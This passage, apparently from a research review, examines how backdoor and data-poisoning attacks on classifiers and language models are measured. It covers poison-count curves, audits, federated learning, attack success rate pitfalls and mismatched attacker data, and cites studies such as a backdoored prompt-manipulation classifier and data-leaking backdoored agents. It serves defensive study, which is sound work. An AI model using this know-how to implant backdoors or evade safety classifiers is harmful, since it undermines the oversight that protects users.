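L is the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, and n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. q, also from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants reflect how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task (a) and to the trigger (c). With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated clean data leaves it at 0.03. However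 much clean data is added, L cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p), so a strong backdoor still requires a minimum number of poisoned examples. In the experiment with 100,000 clean lists, the backdoor began to appear at about 500 poisoned ones.

The effect also appears in image classifiers. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them as 7. The patch almost always worked on new images of those digits, with or without extra clean data. It worked 9.8% of the time on 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had never poisoned, and 60.5% of the time after they added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4.

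The experiments did not include pretraining, and their language models were small, so the findings do not overturn the 250-document result. But they do mean that a test of a suspicious batch of data has to include the kind of clean data the batch would be mixed with in use, because training a model on the batch alone might reveal nothing.

### Measuring a curve instead of one point

A dose-response curve can show whether an attack would still work with half as much poison, which a success rate measured at only one poison count cannot. To draw the curve, a researcher keeps the clean data and training settings fixed, varies the number of poisoned examples from zero upwards, and trains several models at each number.

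Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, shows why the repetitions matter. Lelle attacked a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that classifies prompts as harmless or as attempts to manipulate an AI system. The trigger, a reference to a technical standard, was meant to make the model classify manipulative prompts as harmless. The clean training set had 546 examples. Lelle first trained one model at each of six poison counts. The attack success rate (ASR) was 1.7% with either 0 or 10 poisoned examples and 100% with 25, which looks like a sudden jump.

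Lelle then trained three models at every count of poisoned examples from 15 to 24, with a new random selection each time. Some of the results are below.

| Poisoned examples | Mean ASR (%) | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31.1 | 8.6 |
| 17 | 39.4 | 7.9 |
| 19 | 56.1 | 5.5 |
| 21 | 78.9 | 15.5 |
| 22 | 68.9 | 21.7 |
| 23 | 91.7 | 2.4 |
| 24 | 93.9 | 6.4 |

The apparent jump was a gradual increase. Between 20 and 22 examples, the result depended heavily on chance, so a researcher who ran the experiment once could have reported either a strong attack or a weak one. The dip at 22 is probably noise, since there were only three runs and the results varied so much.

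The success rate needed depends on the attacker. Someone who can send a prompt repeatedly may accept 30%, but a burglar with one chance at a door needs a rate near the top of the curve. The curve also changes with the model and trigger phrase. Lelle reached an ASR of 58% on a model of 7 billion parameters with only five poisoned examples, which had no effect on the smaller model. Using a different trigger phrase lowered the smaller model's average ASR with 25 examples from 100% to 79.4%.

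An attacker can also achieve a higher attack success rate (ASR) with the same number of poisoned examples by choosing which ones to poison. Yang and colleagues picked images that together represent the whole dataset, and averaged an ASR of 96.30% across six combinations of dataset and attack, using 20 to 150 poisoned images in each. This was 4.60 percentage points above the best competing selection method. However, they assume the attacker can see the entire clean training set, and someone who posts pictures on the web cannot choose so carefully.

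### Auditing a training pipeline

A company that wants to know how much poisoned data its system can withstand does not know which attack to test. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) proposes testing one that is easier to learn than any realistic attack. It defines a system's resistance point as the share of poisoned data at which the dose-response curve, which plots attack success rate (ASR) against that share, stops getting steeper and begins to level off. In practice, the paper uses the share at which the ASR is halfway between its lowest and highest values.

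Their test attack links a random pattern covering 5% of the input to one label. They argue that a real attacker would gain nothing from such a large trigger, because a patch that size can fool even a network trained without poisoned data. Real backdoors use smaller or more complicated triggers and should need more poison, so the test attack's resistance point is a lower bound on the resistance point for real backdoors.

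The procedure has four steps:

1. Search for training settings that give high accuracy on the normal task.
2. Train 27 models with poisoning rates from 0.001% to 1%, and find the resistance point.
3. Poison the data at twice that rate, and search for settings that keep accuracy high and the ASR low.
4. Measure the resistance point again with the new settings, on test data that played no part in the search.

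The search changes only hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of labels to scramble at random. Most engineers already run a search like this for accuracy alone. The table gives the results, with percentages converted to numbers of examples.

| Dataset | Training examples | Resistance point before | Resistance point after | Change in accuracy (points) |
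|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.006% (3) | 0.032% (16) | −2.8 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 60,000 | 0.035% (21) | 0.120% (72) | −2.2 |
| CelebA (smiling or not) | 162,770 | 0.031% (50) | 0.121% (197) | −1.4 |
| ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 0.004% (51) | 0.010% (128) | −3.3 |
| RTE (pairs of sentences) | 2,490 | 0.402% (10) | 1.566% (39) | −1.3 |

With better settings, the test attack needed 2.5 to 5.3 times as much poisoned data, and the settings reduced accuracy modestly. The datasets also rank differently by the number of poisoned examples needed than by the percentage. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe ImageNet as easier to poison than FashionMNIST or CelebA because it needs a lower percentage, but it needs more than twice as many poisoned examples as FashionMNIST and about as many as CelebA. RTE needs the highest percentage, which is only ten examples.

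Four more realistic backdoors, tested on CIFAR-10 to check the lower bound, all needed more poison than the test attack. With the original settings, a strengthened version of the clean-label attack Narcissus needed 0.018% of the data, or nine images. A single-pixel trigger needed 97 images, and a pattern that moved and changed size, as a real object would, needed 128. The new settings roughly tripled these numbers. Using real objects as triggers can require much more poison. In a face recognition experiment described later, the attacker had to poison 15% to 25% of the data.

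Greater protection lowers accuracy. Raising the resistance point on CIFAR-10 about ninefold reduced accuracy by 14.8 percentage points, and raising it about a hundredfold reduced accuracy by 42.4 points. The safer settings also reduce accuracy on rare classes. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat pictures, these settings lowered accuracy on cats, probably because a model that learns little from small groups of poisoned examples also tends to learn little from small groups of clean ones.

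At the resistance point, the attack by definition already works about half the time, so the point is not a safety limit. The audit also requires many training runs. A CIFAR-10 run took under ten minutes, but hardly anyone could afford to train a large language model 27 times.

### Compromised devices in federated learning

In federated learning, the attacker has to control devices instead of documents. Each phone or organisation, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which averages them into a shared model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov applied their audit to CIFAR-10 images divided among 100 simulated clients. The resistance point was 4% of the clients, and better settings raised it to 9%.

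Controlling four clients out of 100 is far easier than controlling the same share of a production system, which has many more clients. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, point out that leading attack papers assumed control of up to 25% of clients. Google's Gboard keyboard, which uses federated learning, had about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered 0.1% realistic for an attacker who only alters the data on the phones, and 0.01% for one who also alters the updates the phones send. For Gboard, these shares would still be a million and 100,000 phones, respectively.

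Shejwalkar and colleagues then tested attacks at these shares against plain averaging, with no defence. The table shows the shared model's accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | No attack | Altered data, 0.1% of clients | Altered updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

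Earlier papers had claimed that a single malicious client could stop plain averaging from producing a working model. These results contradict that claim, and Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that federated learning is highly robust in practice. The results for altered data support that conclusion. Altered updates, however, lowered accuracy by nine or ten points on two of the three datasets, which is too much to ignore. Robustness against them depends on simple defences, such as shrinking any unusually large update before averaging. With defences in place, attacks from even 1% of clients lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings. Limiting how much data each client can contribute also worked well against altered data.

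All of these attacks were untargeted, meaning they were designed to lower accuracy on every input. A backdoor might take fewer clients and would not show up in these accuracy figures. The study therefore gives good grounds for rejecting a backdoor paper whose attacker controls 25% of a billion phones, but it does not show how many phones a backdoor would need.

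## What an attack success rate does and does not show

One backdoor can produce very different attack success rates (ASRs), depending on which inputs and trained models the researcher includes. A high ASR can also appear when there is no backdoor.

### Which inputs to count

Some test inputs already belong to the target class. If the target label is "speed limit", a network that gives this label to a speed-limit sign with a sticker on it has classified the sign correctly. The researcher has to leave such inputs out of the attack success rate. *BITE* (2022), which describes an attack on text classifiers, counts only examples from other classes. *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (2022) calls a similar measure the label flip rate.

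Suppose a backdoor works on 40% of inputs from other classes and the network labels every target-class input correctly. On CIFAR-10, where a tenth of the test images belong to the target class, counting those images gives an ASR of 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 40% = 46%. With two equally common classes, such as positive and negative reviews, the same backdoor would have an ASR of 70%, and one that never worked would have an ASR of 50%.

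An average over the remaining classes can still mislead. If an attack works on all images from eight classes but on only 10% of stop signs, the average over the nine is 90%, even though the backdoor is almost useless to an attacker who wants cars to ignore stop signs. The average can also understate an attack. Reese and colleagues describe triggers that the TrojAI programme designed to work on a single source class. Such a trigger could succeed every time on its own class and still average 11% over nine. Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, criticise the common assumption that an attacker wants every source class to receive one target label.

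The choice of trigger and target label also affects the ASR. Reese and colleagues report results for a competition network with 16 backdoors, which all shared the same model and training run. Patches achieved an ASR of 92% to 98%, and styles, which gave the image a texture such as wood grain, achieved 82% to 100%. Everyday objects had much lower rates, from 17.6% for a chair to 42.8% for a donut. Each trigger had its own target label, so the effect of the trigger cannot be separated from that of the label in these results.

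An attack may need to do more than produce the intended label. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) allows for a stricter definition of success in which the network's confidence must also exceed a threshold. If a door opens only when a face recognition system is at least 90% confident, an attack that usually produces the intended name with 60% confidence will usually fail.

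### The baseline rate

A trigger may also cause a model without a Trojan to output the target label. To check, a researcher trains a second model in the same way on clean data and gives it the same triggered inputs. The share of those inputs that the second model assigns to the target label is the baseline rate.

In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) ran this control on several attacks against text classifiers. Some of the triggers were hard to spot because they changed the style or grammar of a whole text instead of inserting a fixed word. The table gives results for BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, with rates in per cent and differences in percentage points.

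| Trigger | Classification task | Clean model | Backdoored model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetic style | Hate speech | 88.55 | 90.04 | 1.49 |
| Poetic style | Film reviews | 79.45 | 93.35 | 13.90 |
| Sentence structure | Film reviews | 25.46 | 98.18 | 72.72 |
| Sentence structure | Offensive language | 3.76 | 99.19 | 95.43 |
| Fixed inserted text | Film reviews | 8.92 | 100 | 91.08 |

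On hate speech, the poetic style succeeded nearly as often without a backdoor as with one. Shen and colleagues found two reasons for such high baseline rates. Rewriting can produce text unlike anything in the training data, which a model may easily misclassify. It can also change the meaning so that the target label becomes correct. Their general conclusion is that the backdoor is not the main reason these stealthy attacks succeed. This fits the style attacks but not the attack on offensive-language classifiers, where the baseline rate was below 4%.

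One proposal is to replace the ASR with the absolute difference between the poisoned model's rate and the clean model's. This is an improvement, but reporting both rates is safer because the difference alone loses information. With a baseline rate of 88.55%, even a perfect backdoor could add only 11.45 points. Taking the absolute value also means that a poisoned model that gave the attacker's intended output less often than the clean one would appear to have a working backdoor.

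High baseline rates are especially likely when an attacker designs the trigger as an adversarial example. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) tested such triggers, made with four networks, on a clean classifier and on one trained with 1% poisoned data. The clean classifier gave the attacker's label to between 41% and 76% of triggered inputs, and the poisoned one to between 82% and 97%. Poisoning added 34 points on average, which shows that it did implant a backdoor, but an attacker who needed only a 76% success rate could have achieved it without poisoning the training data.

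### Natural Trojans

Training that nobody has tampered with can also produce weaknesses that behave like planted triggers. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that learns from aerial photographs to associate football pitches with schools. It might mistake a military base with a pitch for a school, and the base's owner could build a pitch to cause this mistake. Researchers call such weaknesses natural Trojans or natural backdoors. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) uses the term differently. It looks for everyday objects in public photographs that could serve as triggers if someone changed the labels, and the networks it studies are poisoned.

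*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 315 natural backdoors in 56 normally trained models from the internet, with at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one image classifier give the same wrong label to 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews flipped another model's verdict on 90% of the test reviews. Nobody had poisoned these models, so finding a patch with a high ASR does not prove that an attacker planted a backdoor.

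The TrojAI teams tested whether natural Trojans were as strong as planted ones. They used clean and poisoned classifiers trained on pictures of traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. For each network, they searched for a patch that would make it misread signs consistently. They tried three patch sizes, both on the sign and in the background, and repeated each search from five random starting points.

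Large patches worked well on both clean and poisoned networks, probably because the network treated the patch as the main sign. Small background patches usually had an attack success rate below 20%. Small patches on the sign, the closest match to the planted triggers, did better, but only poisoned networks had a few with very high rates. Many of those patches were rediscoveries of the planted trigger. Among successful patches for a source class that had a planted trigger, 73% produced the same wrong label as that trigger. After the teams removed such overlaps, clean and poisoned networks had similar results, and no small patch on a sign exceeded 80%, while the planted triggers worked almost 100% of the time.

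The teams also replaced the optimised patches with plain black ones, random noise and unfamiliar signs. Black and noisy patches placed in the background had no effect at any size. A small black patch on the sign occasionally had a fairly high attack success rate, perhaps because it covered a part of the sign that the network needed to classify it, but the optimised patches always had the highest rate.

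Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack from natural weaknesses. This holds for their traffic-sign networks, but Tao and colleagues' 93.82% patch shows that it is not a general rule. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Many of the TrojAI networks were trained to resist adversarial examples, and the patches tested on them had to work through simulated rain and fog. Tao and colleagues' patch is also a striking example from a large search, whereas the TrojAI result describes a population of networks.

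The right control depends on where the trigger came from. If researchers choose the trigger before training, testing the same trigger on a clean model is enough. If an investigator finds a patch by searching a suspect model, the fair comparison is with the best patch that the same search finds in clean models, as in the TrojAI experiment.

Searching for a model's weaknesses can exaggerate them. In another TrojAI experiment, a satellite-image classifier's error rate on military facilities differed between pictures taken from 8:00 to 9:00 and those taken at other times, with a z-score of −14.3. A z-score is the difference between two rates divided by the variation expected by chance, and a score beyond about 2 in either direction would normally count as significant. But the team tried many time windows and kept the most extreme score, which makes chance differences look larger. Chance is still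 unlikely to explain −14.3, but the test does not establish that the time of day caused the errors.

### False triggers and accidental activation

A second control tests the backdoored model with a false trigger, which resembles the real one but should have no effect. Chen and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that mistakes anyone wearing a particular pair of reading glasses for a chosen person. If a different pair also works, strangers will set off the backdoor by accident.

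Yang, Lin and colleagues ran both controls on a film-review classifier in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* (2021). The trigger was a sentence about watching the film with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend, and the false triggers were shorter versions of it. Clean accuracy was almost unchanged, at 93.41% for the backdoored model and 93.46% for the clean one. The table shows the percentage of reviews that received the target label.

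| Text added to the review | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Full trigger sentence | 6.21 | 95.97 |
| Watched with friends | 6.90 | 94.41 |
| Watched last weekend | 6.70 | 92.65 |
| Watched at a nearby cinema | 5.77 | 39.59 |

The low rates for the clean model show that the backdoor causes the effect. The high rates for the shorter sentences show that the backdoor is imprecise, because these sentences also trigger it. People often write such sentences in reviews, and Yang, Lin and colleagues note that users whose reviews were misclassified could expose the attack. Reporting only the 95.97% attack success rate and the clean accuracy would not have revealed this problem.

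These percentages apply only to reviews that contain the phrase, so the number of accidents also depends on how common the phrase is. If one review in 2,000 mentioned watching with friends, a site that received 100,000 reviews a day would get 50 such reviews. If those reviews otherwise resembled the test reviews, the backdoored model would misclassify about 47 of them.

Rarer triggers cause fewer accidental activations. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested backdoored AI agents on 5,000 ordinary queries. One-word triggers activated the backdoor on 0.8% to 1.2% of them, and two-word combinations on 0.2% to 0.3%, while the ASR exceeded 94% in every configuration. Even a 0.2% rate would mean 200 accidental activations a day for a service with 100,000 daily queries. The real number could be higher, because the test queries came from a general collection and the attacker's intended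 targets may use the trigger words more often. According to Reese and colleagues, common phrases are harder to notice than random words but make less precise triggers, because they also appear in innocent text.

An attacker can train a model to ignore false triggers, as Yang, Lin and colleagues did in their attack. This requires extra training examples or control over training, so the threat model has to allow for it. Souly and colleagues measured precision in their language-switching experiments by giving the model similar but incorrect triggers, which rarely made it switch language.

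Damage to ordinary performance can also expose a backdoor, but average accuracy can hide that damage. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports success rates of 96.7% to 100% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, while clean accuracy fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. Both datasets have ten classes, so if the classes were equally common and the whole loss fell on one of them, accuracy on that class could have dropped by as much as 33 points. The damage from the bomb trigger in *BadNets* was concentrated in a similar way, on speed-limit signs.

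### Training runs and missing failures

Each attack success rate is measured on one trained model, and Lelle's repeated runs showed how much it can change after retraining. Veldanda and Garg found that the properties of backdoored networks vary significantly with training settings such as the learning rate, and that a defence that works on a network trained with some settings may fail on one trained with others.

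Researchers may also discard models in which the attack did not take hold. The TrojAI programme did this openly, and in one round with large language models it accepted a poisoned model only if every trigger had an ASR above 95%. In a round with question-answering models, it required a score above 0.75 on triggered inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. A team later examined rejected models that still answered ordinary questions well. Most scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on triggered inputs and none scored above 0.6, so the attack was far from working in these models.

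The programme needed working backdoors to test its detectors, so it was reasonable to select for them. The more than 28,000 models left over included both surplus models and failures, so nobody can calculate how often attacks failed from that total. Readers therefore cannot use the near-perfect success rates of the accepted models to predict what an attacker would achieve.

Suppose six out of ten training runs give an ASR of 98% and the other four give 20%. A paper that reports only the six successes will give an average of 98%, while the average over all ten is 66.8%. The 98% figure is fair for an attacker who publishes a finished model, because they can train ten and release the best. But an attacker who poisons a company's data gets whatever model the company trains, and has a 40% chance of ending up with a poor backdoor.

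### How precise is the percentage?

Even for one model, an ASR is an estimate from a limited number of trials. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 190 successes in 200 trials, p is 0.95 and the interval runs from about 91% to 97%. With one success in one trial, as with the *BadNets* photograph of a stop sign with a Post-it note on it, the interval runs from 21% to 100%.

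The formula assumes that the trials are independent and represent the inputs the attacker will face. Two hundred video frames of one sign, taken seconds apart, contain much less information than photographs of 200 signs. The interval also doesn't account for how retraining the model might change the success rate, because all 200 trials used the same trained model.

To estimate variation between models, a researcher has to train several and treat each model's ASR as one observation. Researchers commonly train three, which is often too few. In Lelle's experiment with 22 poisoned examples, three models had a mean ASR of 68.9% and a standard deviation of 21.7 points. A conventional 95% interval for the mean would run from about 15% to beyond 100%, so it would be hard to predict a fourth model's ASR from these runs alone.

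### Repeated attempts and the cost of failure

A backdoor that usually fails may still be useful to someone who can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With an ASR of 30%, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. Reese and colleagues make the same point about models that are exposed to the trigger many times or have many users, and they add that weaker backdoors may need less poisoned data and be less conspicuous. The table shows the ASR an attacker needs for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

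| Independent attempts | ASR needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |

A clean model is also more likely to make at least one mistake when it gets more attempts. A 6% error rate on one attempt becomes 27% over five independent attempts, so a fair comparison gives the clean model as many attempts as the backdoored one. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* counted a prompt as successful if any of 32 attempts worked, so its rates are not comparable with rates for a single attempt.

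Attempts are often far from independent. A trigger might always work on 30% of faces and never on the rest. Its ASR across a test set would be 30%, but a burglar with one of the other faces would fail every time, so a randomly chosen burglar would have the same 30% chance of success with five attempts as with one. Attempts are closer to independent when someone sends varied prompts to a language model, provided that the model's answers vary.

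A failed attempt may also end the attack. Suppose attempts are independent, but each failure has a 50% chance of raising an alarm that stops further attempts. The chance of success within five attempts falls from 83% to 46%, and allowing more attempts barely raises it. If every failure raises the alarm, the chance stays at 30%, the same as for a single attempt.

Whether a single attempt is worthwhile depends partly on how much the attacker loses if it fails. If the attacker gains B from success and loses C from failure, an attempt is profitable on average only when the probability of success, p, is greater than C/(B + C). A burglar who would lose nine times as much from arrest as they would gain from the burglary needs an ASR above 90%, so a backdoor with an ASR of 30% would be no use. Someone sending prompts from disposable accounts loses almost nothing when one fails, and could profit from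 a backdoor that works 3% of the time.

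## When the attacker's data differ from the victim's

In the standard experiment, the attacker and victim share one dataset. An outsider who wants a backdoor in a carmaker's sign classifier might have to gather photographs of signs from the web and use them to design the trigger and the poisoned examples. These photographs are called surrogate data because they stand in for the carmaker's own. Surrogate–victim shift is any difference between the two collections in what the examples look like, which labels they have or how common each kind is. An attacker who publishes a model can face the same kind of shift if the victim adapts it to data the attacker has never seen.

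The collections may come from different sources, such as American and German roads. The attacker may have no images of some classes, or may have the classes in different proportions, with stop signs in half of the attacker's images but only one in a hundred of the victim's. The victim's labels may contain errors that interfere with the pattern the attacker wants the network to learn. The victim's camera may have a lower resolution and miss details that the attacker relied on. The victim's data may also change after the attack, for example when a country redesigns its signs, and the victim may retrain the model on the new data. Most of the experiments below change the source of the data but keep the classes the same or similar, and none isolates the effect of label errors.

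### Early evidence that the set-up matters

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues repeated four published attacks, two that use triggers and two that target a single image without one. They first copied the original experiments as closely as they could, then changed one condition at a time. They ran each test 100 times, choosing images and classes at random each time. Three of the original papers had used 10 to 50 trials, and two of those had mostly tested one pair of classes.

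When Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced the original experiments, the two trigger attacks succeeded in 86% and 69% of trials. Three of the four attacks had been presented as threats to transfer learning, in which a developer takes a network trained on one dataset and trains it further on another, but the original experiments used CIFAR-10 for both stages. When Schwarzschild and colleagues started from a network trained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, all but one of the four attacks became less effective.

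One benchmark combined separate datasets with ordinary training practices and a strict limit on how much the attacker could alter each image. In its CIFAR-10 transfer test, the attacker poisoned 25 of 2,500 images and knew the victim's pre-trained network exactly. The two trigger attacks succeeded in 5% and 10% of trials. Random guessing among the ten classes would give the target label 10% of the time.

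The mismatch in data explains only part of this drop, because the benchmark also changed the network and the training. Standard practices such as randomly flipping and cropping the training images were enough to reduce the success rate of one triggerless attack from 92% to 51% and of the other from 88% to 19%. The attacker still took the images to poison from the victim's own fine-tuning data, which an outsider could not do.

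### Why a mismatch can weaken an attack

In *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied attackers who hold only part of the data. Their victim combines private images with images from several public sources, and the attacker can poison only some of the public ones. They restricted the attacker to a small number of images, to images from only a few classes, or to images from a different source. They ran each experiment five times.

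Each restriction lowered the attack success rate (ASR), and the drop was largest for a trigger that blends a faint pattern into the whole image. Attackers who had data from only certain classes generally did worse than those whose data came from a different source. Attacks were hardest when the attacker had only images of the target class and left their labels correct.

Li, Sun and colleagues attribute these losses to what they call entanglement. A network learns from everything in a poisoned image, including its ordinary content. Suppose the attacker has only pictures of warning signs, adds a yellow sticker to them and labels them "speed limit". The network may learn to associate the label with the combination of the sticker and the sign's triangular shape. A stop sign with the sticker lacks the triangle, so the network is less likely to answer "speed limit". This can also happen when the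 trigger is a simple patch, because the problem comes from the images around the trigger.

Many recent attacks compute a trigger by using a model trained on surrogate data to search for a small change that pushes the model's output towards the target label. The search can find a quirk of that model, which models trained on other data may not share. A plain yellow square avoids this problem because it isn't tuned to a dataset.

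A public model can partly make up for the missing data. Li, Sun and colleagues used CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, to design stronger triggers and to suppress the ordinary content of the poisoned images. On CIFAR-100, when only the number of images was restricted, a plain patch had an attack success rate of 87.8% on one network, compared with 98.4% and 98.8% for the two triggers designed with CLIP.

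When the attacker had only target-class images, suppressing the ordinary content raised the ASR by 110% to 229%, depending on the trigger. These are relative increases (a rise from 10% to 32.9% would count as 229%), so they do not show that the attack became reliable. The suppression method also requires the names of the victim's classes, which an attacker could guess for a sign classifier but perhaps not for a factory's private list of defects.

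### Nine pairs of code datasets

*Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most complete test of surrogate–victim shift among these studies. It used three collections of Python code (Py150, CodeSearchNet and a third abbreviated PyT) and tested all nine pairings of the attacker's surrogate data with the victim's training data. The victim's model learned to suggest names for functions, and the attacker wanted it to suggest "load_data" whenever the trigger was present. The trigger was a set of renamed variables, chosen separately for each piece of code. Poisoned examples made up 5% of the training data.

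They compared an existing attack, AFRAIDOOR, with their own, STAB. Both compute triggers on a surrogate model. Ordinary training can end at weights where a small change would greatly increase the model's errors, and triggers tuned to such a model tend to fail on a victim's model, whose weights are different. STAB instead trains the surrogate to reach weights where small changes matter little, in the hope that its triggers will also work on other models. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent for one of the two code models they tested.

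| Attack | Surrogate data | Victim: Py150 | Victim: CodeSearchNet | Victim: PyT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFRAIDOOR | Py150 | 76.48 | 86.23 | 72.34 |
| AFRAIDOOR | CodeSearchNet | 65.64 | 94.64 | 76.37 |
| AFRAIDOOR | PyT | 63.31 | 91.30 | 79.51 |
| STAB | Py150 | 77.19 | 94.38 | 78.97 |
| STAB | CodeSearchNet | 76.86 | 94.82 | 79.48 |
| STAB | PyT | 76.62 | 94.46 | 79.83 |

Comparing results down a column shows the effect of mismatched data because the victim stays the same. Against Py150, AFRAIDOOR's ASR was 76.48% with matching data and 63.31% with PyT as the surrogate, a loss of 13 percentage points. Its average loss over the six mismatched pairs was 7.7 points, while STAB never lost more than 0.9 points. Comparing across columns would be misleading because some victims are easier to attack than others. For example, AFRAIDOOR had a higher ASR against CodeSearchNet with a mismatched surrogate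 than against Py150 with matching data.

STAB's advantage over the best comparable attack across datasets is 12.4% in the abstract. The average advantage is 7.5 percentage points over all 24 mismatched combinations in the study, which include a second code model and a second task. Both attacks performed about the same on clean code.

All three collections contain public Python code, so the grid does not show what would happen if the victim trained on a company's private code or on another language. Chang and colleagues also say that fixed triggers, such as a line of code that never runs, transfer well between datasets. They left these triggers out of the grid because a filter for unnatural code caught almost all of them. An attacker who chooses a fixed trigger to cope with mismatched data may therefore make the poison easier to find.

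### A working trigger in a useless model

An attack prepared on the wrong data can keep a high ASR while ruining the model that contains it. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who publishes a backbone, a large image model that others adapt to their own tasks. The victim leaves the backbone's weights unchanged and learns a border of pixels to place around every image, which makes the backbone's outputs fit the new task. The attacker has to guess the task in advance and prepare the backdoor on surrogate data.

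In the main experiments, the attacker and victim each had half of the same dataset. With CIFAR-10 and one type of backbone, the ASR was 98.66%, compared with 12.44% for the same trigger on a clean model. The backdoored backbone also gave a clean accuracy of 91.04%, compared with 51.58% for one without a backdoor, because the attacker had already trained the backdoored one on the victim's task. A developer who tried both would probably have chosen the backdoored one.

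Yang, Wen and colleagues then replaced the attacker's half of CIFAR-10 with STL-10, a set of larger photographs of similar subjects, and used a smaller backbone. The backdoor still worked, with an attack success rate of 97.64%. But the backdoored model no longer had an accuracy advantage to attract victims, since its clean accuracy was 54.16%, compared with 54.10% for an honest backbone. The difference in resolution was probably less of an obstacle than it sounds, because the procedure enlarges all images to the same size before they enter the backbone.

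When the surrogate data were UTKFace, a set of faces labelled by gender, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 79.26%, but clean accuracy was 11.50%, barely better than guessing among ten classes. Help Net Security concluded in *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* that the victim would notice something was wrong. Yang, Wen and colleagues reply that model providers usually know something about what their clients plan to do. That assumption is reasonable for a supplier with a contract, but less so for someone who uploads a model for strangers to download.

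The trigger may not have worked in the UTKFace test. A model that labelled every image "automobile", with or without the trigger, would have an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10. To rule this out, a researcher has to report how often the model gives the target label to clean images from other classes.

*BackWeak* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) gives an example of this problem in knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a small student network to imitate a large teacher. The paper assumes that the attacker publishes the teacher. In its reimplementation of an older attack, ADBA, on 50 ImageNet classes, one student had an attack success rate of 93.17% but a clean accuracy of 18.90%. Adding the trigger raised the probability of the target label by only 11 points, so the student was already giving that label to most images.

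On CIFAR-10, ADBA's trigger produced the target label 91.62% of the time in a backdoored student model and 95.64% of the time in a clean one. When a trigger works without the backdoor, the attack can appear to survive any change of data.

Wang and Zhao designed their own trigger to have little effect on clean models, and its ASR on the clean teacher was only 4.89%. They first gave the attacker and victim separate halves of CIFAR-10, then trained the students on CINIC-10 to test a change of source. The ASR stayed high, and with one distillation method it rose slightly, from 98.53% to 99.57%. But the teacher's clean accuracy fell from 87.17% to 64.58%. A clean teacher trained on CIFAR-10 would probably also do worse on CINIC-10, so the backdoor may not have caused the drop. Even so, a developer who tested the teacher on CINIC-10 before using it might well look for a better one.

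CINIC-10 is also a mild test. It has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 and combines CIFAR-10's own images with others from ImageNet, so the attacker's and victim's data partly come from the same source. The result is good evidence that the backdoor tolerates a moderate change in the images, but it is little evidence about victims whose data have different classes.

The victim's training settings can matter more than this change of data. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the attack success rate was 97.43% when students gave equal weight to the teacher's outputs and the true labels, but 18.51% when the teacher's outputs had a tenth of the weight.

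A plain white patch transferred less well than the computed trigger here. Its ASR was 98.50% in the teacher and 75.26% to 91.42% in the students, while the computed trigger achieved at least 97.43% in students of the same type. A simple trigger has no obvious advantage because the students are never trained on images containing the trigger and can learn the backdoor only from the teacher's outputs on clean images.

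### Tabular data, drift and retraining

Banks and hospitals often train models on tables in which each row is a customer or patient and each column is a fact about them. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) attacked such models with a trigger that changes the values in a row. They tested the attack with less data, altered test data, and retraining after the data had changed.

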